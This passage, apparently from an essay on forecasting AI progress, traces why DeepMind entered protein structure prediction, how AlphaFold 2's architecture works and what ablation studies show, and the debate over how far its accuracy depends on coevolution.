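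None of these accounts mentions contact prediction as a reason to begin. Deep contact networks could hardly have been a reason, because CASP12 had not yet started and Xu's first preprint would not appear for another six months. The CASP11 results were available, but Hassabis seems not to have seen them as the start of a rising trend. The slides for his Nobel lecture (Hassabis, 2024) describe the period before AlphaFold as a decade without much progress.

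The team's first experiments also support this. The team tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, because it had worked for Go. This went badly, partly because protein folding has no opponent to play against. The team turned to networks trained on known structures, and to coevolution, only after that.

DeepMind therefore entered because it trusted its own methods and because the problem had good data and a clear score. Yet it ended up using coevolution, residual networks and distance prediction, much as Xu did. Two teams with such different starting points reached similar methods, which is good evidence that the direction of progress was foreseeable, even though DeepMind did not base its decision to enter on such a forecast.

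### People, computers and secrecy

Commercial interest was a poor guide to which outsider would enter the field. Drug companies had far more to gain from protein structures than Alphabet did, and some owned large private collections of them, but AlQuraishi complained that they did almost no research on prediction methods.

DeepMind's small team began with about half a dozen people, mostly generalists in machine learning. AlQuraishi put it at around ten by CASP13, compared with perhaps a few hundred academics working on the problem. The team also had expertise in proteins. John Jumper had simulated them at a private laboratory and written a doctorate on the subject, and David Jones, whose group had built the best contact predictor of 2014, advised the team.

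The final system did not need extraordinary computing power either. Senior and colleagues trained one network in about five days on eight GPU workers, so training the final system's four networks would have taken about 20 days on the same machines. Folding a chain of 150 residues used about 100 ordinary processors in parallel. A well-equipped university group could have managed this, and the Baker group had long used more computing power than this, donated by volunteers.

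These figures leave out the failed experiments. DeepMind tried reinforcement learning, a network that generated fragments, another that scored finished models, and several ways of searching before it settled on gradient descent. AlQuraishi doubted that the team would have found the simple solution without being able to try ideas so quickly. That takes computers and professional software engineers, and academic laboratories had almost no such engineers.

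Academic groups also shared less. AlQuraishi described a two-year cycle in which each group kept its discoveries to itself until the CASP results were out, whereas machine-learning researchers usually published within months. DeepMind's team could combine ideas every day, while Xu's distance predictions and Zhang's engine stayed in separate laboratories throughout the contest.

Secrecy was only part of the explanation, however. By January 2017, Xu's group had published its contact network and a suggestion to predict distances. Many rivals adopted the network before CASP13, but few acted on the suggestion.

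### The failed forecast for CASP15

Outsiders had some hint of DeepMind's plans before CASP13. Jumper told Kahn that he applied to work there after hearing a rumour that the company was interested in proteins. But even people who knew about the project could not have known that DeepMind would enter the contest, or how well it would do.

Predicting entry remained difficult after the company had won twice. The forecast of 90% for an Alphabet win at CASP15, from 127 people on Metaculus, combined two probabilities:

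P(win) = P(enter) × P(win if it enters)

Alphabet's chance of winning could not exceed its chance of entering, so a 90% forecast of a win required at least a 90% chance of entry. The sceptical essay put the chance of a win at 40%. On that forecast, if Alphabet had a 90% chance of winning once it entered, its chance of entering was 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44%.

Metaculus gave no reason for DeepMind's absence when the question resolved No. One plausible reason is that the company had little left to prove in the contest. In 2022 it published predicted structures for almost every known protein, about 200 million, which served its stated aim of being useful to biologists better than a third win would have.

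The forecasters probably judged DeepMind's ability correctly but overlooked its motives. In 2017, anyone predicting the winner of CASP13 would have had to judge both without any earlier result from DeepMind to use as evidence.

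## What AlphaFold 2 needed beyond contact prediction

AlphaFold 1 extended methods that academic groups had already published, but DeepMind replaced almost all of it for CASP14. The new design became public in July 2021 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). For the eight months before that, outsiders had only a diagram and a short talk, and some of their guesses about the design were wrong. With the full design, we can ask which parts had precedents, how much each part contributed, and how far the system still depended on coevolution.

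### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 1 predicted distances from couplings and then built a structure from those distances in a separate stage, which could not recover information that the earlier stages had discarded. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that predicts atomic positions from the alignment, so training can adjust every part of it to improve the final structure. It still predicts distances between residues, but only as an additional training objective.

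AlphaFold 2's inputs were conventional. Carlos Outeiral, a computational biologist who peer-reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, notes in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) that most CASP14 entrants collected related sequences and templates in much the same way.

AlphaFold 2 keeps its working results in two tables. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has an entry for every pair of residues, like a contact map, but each entry holds 128 numbers. The Evoformer is a stack of 48 blocks, each of which updates both tables.

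Many of these updates use attention, a calculation that gives some inputs more weight than others and sets the weights afresh for every protein. Within each sequence of the alignment, the weight that residue i gives to residue j is

w_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), where s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √c + b_ij

The network calculates q_i and k_j, each a list of c numbers, from its current description of the two residues. The term b_ij comes from the pair table. If a residue's scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the pair table already indicates that the third residue is close and adds 2 to its score, the weights become 42%, 16% and 42%. A hypothesis about the structure thus changes how much weight the network gives each residue when it processes the alignment.

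Information also flows from the alignment to the pair representation. For each pair of positions, every block multiplies the numbers at one position by those at the other within each sequence, then sums the results over all sequences. If the numbers were yes-or-no codes for amino acids, the sums would be the pair counts that direct coupling analysis starts from. In AlphaFold 2 the numbers are learned, and they change from block to block as the structural hypothesis improves.

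The pair table has its own updates, based on triangles. Three distances in a real structure must obey the triangle inequality, so the entries for pairs i–k and j–k carry information about the pair i–j. One kind of triangle update is, in outline,

change in z_ij = Σ_k a_ik × b_jk

where a and b are numbers calculated from the pair table. For a protein of 150 residues, this combines 150³, or about 3.4 million, triangles. Nothing forces the result to obey the inequality. The design only makes the relationship easy to learn. AlQuraishi, who also reviewed the paper, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many groups, including his own, had been trying to impose such constraints mathematically.

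After the Evoformer, a structure module builds the protein in three dimensions. It treats each residue as a free-floating triangle of backbone atoms. All the triangles start at the same point, and eight rounds of updates move and rotate them into place. The module may break the chain during these updates, which lets every part of the protein move at once. It uses invariant point attention, which lowers the attention score between two residues when points attached to them lie far apart in space. Rotating the whole protein leaves those distances unchanged, so the result does not depend on how the protein is oriented.

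Training aligns the predicted and true structures on each residue in turn, measures the error in every atom's position each time, and caps large errors. This also teaches the network to tell a protein from its mirror image, which it could not learn from distances alone.

The network then feeds its output back in as input up to three more times, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. To track how the prediction changes, they trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein over four passes. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the right structure appeared within the first few blocks. ORF8, a coronavirus protein of only 106 residues, needed nearly all of them.

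Two further training methods drew on sequences without known structures. The researchers hid or altered amino acids in the alignment and trained the network to restore them, which encouraged it to learn how positions vary together. They also used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from experimental structures.

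### Which parts had precedents

Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network built on attention, for machine translation in 2017. By the end of 2019, other researchers had applied such networks to images and protein sequences, but the results had not changed structure prediction. rawMSA, a program Mirabello and Wallner published in 2019, learned directly from the alignment instead of from couplings. It converted the alignment into information about pairs of residues only once, whereas AlphaFold 2 does so in every block.

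The first networks to predict structure directly from sequence came from AlQuraishi in 2018 and from Ingraham and colleagues a few months later. AlQuraishi's network read the protein one residue at a time and built the chain from predicted angles. Both models performed worse than coevolution methods because they used single sequences or limited evolutionary information. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi concedes that limiting the input this way may have been a strategic mistake.

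In 2019, Ingraham and colleagues also published a protein design network that described each residue's surroundings from that residue's own position and orientation. AlQuraishi thinks this network inspired invariant point attention. In December 2020, he and others had instead guessed that the inspiration was a line of work based on group theory.

| Part of AlphaFold 2 | Public by the end of 2017 | Added by the end of 2019 |
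|---|---|---|
| Attention | Machine translation | Images and protein sequences |
| Learning from the alignment itself | No prominent example | rawMSA |
| Triangle updates | The triangle inequality, in distance geometry | No prominent network built around it |
| Sequence to structure in one network | No prominent example | AlQuraishi's and Ingraham's models |
| Attention in three dimensions | No prominent example | Ingraham's design network |
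| Recycling | Repeated refinement in computer vision | Little change |
| Restoring hidden symbols | Early forms in language processing | BERT, a language model from Google |
| Training on the model's own predictions | Older forms of self-training | A successful version for images, in a late preprint |

A reader in 2017 could therefore have found at least a loose precedent for five of these eight parts, mostly outside protein research. By the end of 2019 all eight had one, but the precedents were scattered across translation, computer vision, protein design and structure prediction. AlQuraishi judged that the finished system contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers. This fits Yudkowsky's description of AlphaFold 2 as a combination of known pieces that was hard to foresee.

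A shortage of structures or sequences can't explain why nobody built such a system sooner, because the data were available early. The experimental structures used in training had all been released by 30 April 2018, before CASP13 began. AlphaFold 2's largest sequence collection, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), holds 2.2 billion sequences, and two of its main sources were collections from May and November 2017. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised processors. Outeiral later estimated the cost at roughly $80,000 in 2026 prices, not counting failed experiments.

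### What happens when parts are removed

Jumper and colleagues ran ablation tests, training versions of AlphaFold 2 with one part or another missing. They scored these versions on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 recent structures without close templates. Many parts contributed to the system's accuracy, and no single one explained it.

AlQuraishi was most surprised that removing invariant point attention, which many observers had considered the central part of the system, barely changed the results. Removing recycling as well caused a considerable drop, so either one can compensate for much of the loss of the other. He also describes the loss from removing recycling alone as small, though Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy.

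AlphaFold 2 refines its pair table with two kinds of triangle update, one of them a form of attention. Networks with only one kind still produced accurate structures, but networks with both did better. Training on the network's own predictions also helped considerably, though the network reached high accuracy without it. Training the network to restore hidden amino acids mattered most for proteins with shallow alignments.

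AlphaFold 2's network reached its accuracy before any physical simulation began. After the network finishes, a conventional physics program adjusts the model to remove impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms, but this step did not raise GDT_TS. Before CASP14, a forecaster might have expected, as AlQuraishi had, that the last few ångströms would require better physical simulation.

Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, removed parts from an already trained OpenFold network, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. They tested it on 154 proteins that it normally predicts well. The table shows their results alongside DeepMind's results from rerunning the CASP14 targets with fewer database sequences to search.

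| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search without BFD | Mean GDT_TS falls by 0.4 |
| Search without MGnify, another metagenomic collection | Mean GDT_TS falls by 0.7 |
| Search without either | Mean GDT_TS falls by 6.1 |
| Skip all attention in the Evoformer except one kind, column attention | Median loss of 0.089 in TM-score |
| Skip the transition layers of the pair table | Median loss of 0.765 |
| Skip the transition layers of the alignment table | Median loss of 0.829 |

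Transition layers are ordinary network layers that process each entry of a table separately, and AlphaFold 2 did not introduce them. Removing them does so much damage partly because the rest of the network had learned to rely on them. A network trained without them might have done better than one that lost them after training, so these figures don't show how the ideas behind AlphaFold 2 rank in importance.

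OpenFold lost little accuracy with column attention alone, and Hayes and Krishnan conclude from this that it relies heavily on evolutionary relationships. But that version still had one kind of triangle update, and accuracy was poor when they removed both kinds. The network needed the alignment and a way to model geometry.

### How many sequences AlphaFold 2 needs

The AlphaFold 2 paper shows that accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 effective sequences at a typical position, and that sequences beyond about 100 bring only small gains. In December 2020, AlQuraishi had thought that accuracy hardly depended on alignment depth.

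In 2017, Ovchinnikov and colleagues needed about 780 sequence clusters for a 150-residue protein to build models about as good as template-based ones. By a rough comparison, AlphaFold 2 needed between an eighth and a twenty-sixth as many sequences and produced much better models.

The lower threshold matters especially for free modelling at CASP. The median free-modelling target in 2016 had 42 effective sequences by Buchan and Jones's count, far too few for the older methods but probably enough for AlphaFold 2, although the count used for AlphaFold 2's threshold may treat similar sequences differently. A forecaster who was waiting for the databases to grow would have expected many of these proteins to remain too hard to model for years.

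The database tests in the table above support the same conclusion. Without its two large metagenomic collections, AlphaFold 2's mean score at CASP14 would have fallen from 88 to about 82. Scores for most targets hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. New sequences greatly improved the predictions for some difficult proteins, but they account for only a small part of AlphaFold 2's lead over other groups, which could use the same public collections.

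Jumper and colleagues suggest that the threshold may exist because the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right structure in its early stages, but relies on it much less when refining the details.

### The other CASP14 groups as a control

Other groups' results at CASP14 show roughly where the published methods led without AlphaFold 2's new design. According to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, DeepMind's talks at CASP13 gave enough detail for many groups to reproduce AlphaFold 1 right away. They then had about a year and a half before CASP14.

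AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next-best method, both excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. On the hardest targets, the second-best models usually scored below 60 on GDT_TS, so the best of the other groups had roughly reached AlphaFold 1's 2018 level, on somewhat harder targets.

The next-best group's results were close to what gradualists would have predicted for the field without AlphaFold 2. From those results, AlQuraishi concluded that his own expectation, a median error of 4 Å by 2022, would have been about right.

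The comparison is imperfect, partly because the gap between DeepMind and the other groups reflects differences in resources as well as ideas. AlQuraishi found that AlphaFold 2 used less computing than he had expected, but he thought the software engineering would be the hardest part for universities to copy. He also attributes much of the other groups' progress since CASP13 to AlphaFold 1, so without DeepMind the field would probably have scored even lower.

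The control also measures what other groups did, which may be less than the published ideas allowed. Attention and single-network models were public by 2019, and a group that had combined them with deep alignments might have done much better. Soon after CASP14, the Baker group built RoseTTAFold, a network with some features similar to AlphaFold 2's. By then the group had DeepMind's outline and, more importantly, knew that such accuracy was possible. AlQuraishi therefore leaves RoseTTAFold out when he estimates how far universities were behind DeepMind. He first guessed ten years and a friend guessed two, but after reading the AlphaFold 2 paper he settled on at least five or six.

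### Reading coevolution or judging structures

Researchers still disagree about what AlphaFold 2 learned. Some think it recognises folds from evolutionary data, much as earlier methods did, and adds comparatively small refinements. Others think it learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a sequence fits a given structure, and uses coevolution to find a good starting point. For the earlier program Rosetta, researchers had designed the energy function by hand.

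James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested the energy-function interpretation in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence without any related sequences, and supplied a candidate structure as a template. They removed the template's amino acid identities and most of its side chains, so that the network's output would depend on whether the sequence suited the shape. They then calculated a score from the network's confidence and how far it altered the candidate.

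They tried this on 133 proteins with thousands of candidate structures each. The average rank correlation between their score and the candidates' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function and 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task. So AlphaFold 2 could recognise good structures, but it could not find them without related sequences or a template. Its average TM-score when it predicted the same proteins without either was only 0.408.

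AlphaFold 2 had probably seen many of those 133 proteins during training, which would make them easier to recognize. The researchers therefore repeated the test on models that automatic servers had submitted to CASP14, whose targets were new. The score again beat every ranking method entered in the contest. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 can judge structures without coevolution, but it does not show that the score follows real physics, since a network could also learn from known proteins what a plausible structure looks like. *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information* (Gut and Lemmin, 2024) found that AlphaFold 2 needed physically sensible beta-carbon positions to interpret a template correctly.

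Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Match and Correct* that the two readings can both be partly right. They ran 552 proteins through OpenFold without recycling and trained simple models to estimate the final distances from the pair table after each block. On average, the structures they rebuilt from those distances had the right fold by the ninth block, with a TM-score above 0.5, and scored above 0.7 by the eighteenth. Accuracy then stalled until about block 33 and rose again towards the end. Violations of the triangle inequality also fell in two episodes.

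This pattern is consistent with a network that finds the fold early and corrects the geometry later, but the study included only proteins that OpenFold predicts well. Ordinary errors in the estimated distances may also partly explain the timing of the violations.

By 2017, the coevolution papers had given good evidence that a program could use alignments to find the right fold, but almost none that a network could learn from known structures to judge fine detail better than Rosetta did. If AlphaFold 2 gained its last few ångströms of accuracy from that ability, progress in contact prediction was a poor guide for forecasting that gain, as AlQuraishi's view implies. The lower sequence threshold and the lack of improvement in contact precision after 2018 both fit this explanation.

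### Proteins with few relatives

Proteins without known relatives test how well a model can predict structure using only what it learned in training. In *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*, Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues (2026) examined 8,974 groups of proteins found only in root-knot nematodes, worms that attack crops. They ran AlphaFold 2 on small alignments from within the genus, and also ran ESMFold and OmegaFold, which need only one sequence.

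All three had typical confidence scores below 70 out of 100, the usual boundary between low and high confidence. The lower the scores, the more the programs' predicted structures differed. Nobody has solved any of these proteins' structures experimentally, so the low scores can't prove that the predictions are wrong. Ordinary proteins from the same worms scored only around 70. Two of three independent disorder predictors found no more floppy regions without a fixed shape in the orphans than in the ordinary proteins, which is evidence against such regions explaining the difference in scores.

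Programs that take a single sequence as input still depend partly on evolutionary information. ESMFold relies on a language model trained on millions of protein sequences. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (2025) describes a test in which an earlier model from the same family received no alignment but still predicted contacts less well for proteins with fewer known relatives.

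*GhostFold* (Mishra and Briney, 2025) uses a language model to generate sequences that should share the target's fold, and gives them to AlphaFold 2 as an alignment in place of the missing relatives. On 36 orphan proteins with known structures, this was more accurate for most targets than ESMFold, OmegaFold, or AlphaFold 2 with real alignments. For 12 of the 36, none of these methods produced an accurate structure.

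They then made the best alignments they could by generating sequences to fit the experimental structures, which no real predictor could do. The coevolution signal matched the true contacts almost perfectly, but AlphaFold 2 still failed on about 20% of the proteins, so coevolution isn't always enough. Artificial sequences may also cause problems for a network trained on natural ones, since AlphaFold 2's confidence became a much less reliable guide to its accuracy with Mishra and Briney's invented relatives.

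Designed proteins have no natural relatives, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts them well. Designers favour simple, stable folds, which leave fewer plausible shapes to search. In Mishra and Briney's tests on 55 designed proteins, AlphaFold 2's confidence rose steadily with each round of recycling when it had only the sequence, but was high from the first pass when it was given invented relatives. This is expected under the energy-function interpretation, because a good alignment should shorten the search.

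### Has coevolution run out?

In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Outeiral (2026) argues that progress since AlphaFold 2 has slowed because its successors still depend on coevolution. He doubts that a lack of data or computing power is the main cause. The number of experimental structures has grown from about 140,000 in 2018 to 240,000, training AlphaFold 2 was cheap, and investors have since put billions of dollars into companies in the field. He thinks the networks have mostly learned how proteins are related, and much less about the physics that holds them together.

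His best evidence concerns drugs and other small molecules, which have no evolutionary history. In one experiment, researchers took a protein that binds ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and replaced every residue lining the binding pocket with glycine, which removed the side chains that hold ATP in place. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system for proteins and the molecules they bind, and three similar programs still put ATP in the same position.

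A simpler explanation for the slowdown on single proteins is that AlphaFold 2 was already close to the practical limit of accuracy in 2020, which left any successor little room to improve.

Antibodies are harder to reconcile with the argument. Their binding loops vary too quickly to carry a useful coevolution signal, yet several companies now design working antibodies, and AlphaFold 3's confidence scores help pick out the successful ones. Outeiral answers that only a few loops are uncertain, so a learned energy function can handle the small search. He therefore accepts much of the energy-function reading, and his objection mainly concerns problems where the search is large and evolutionary information doesn't narrow it.

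IsoDDE, a newer system from Alphabet's drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, roughly doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the cases least like its training data. Outeiral regards it as an incremental improvement. But Isomorphic has published little about how it works, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from a better network or from the company's private data.
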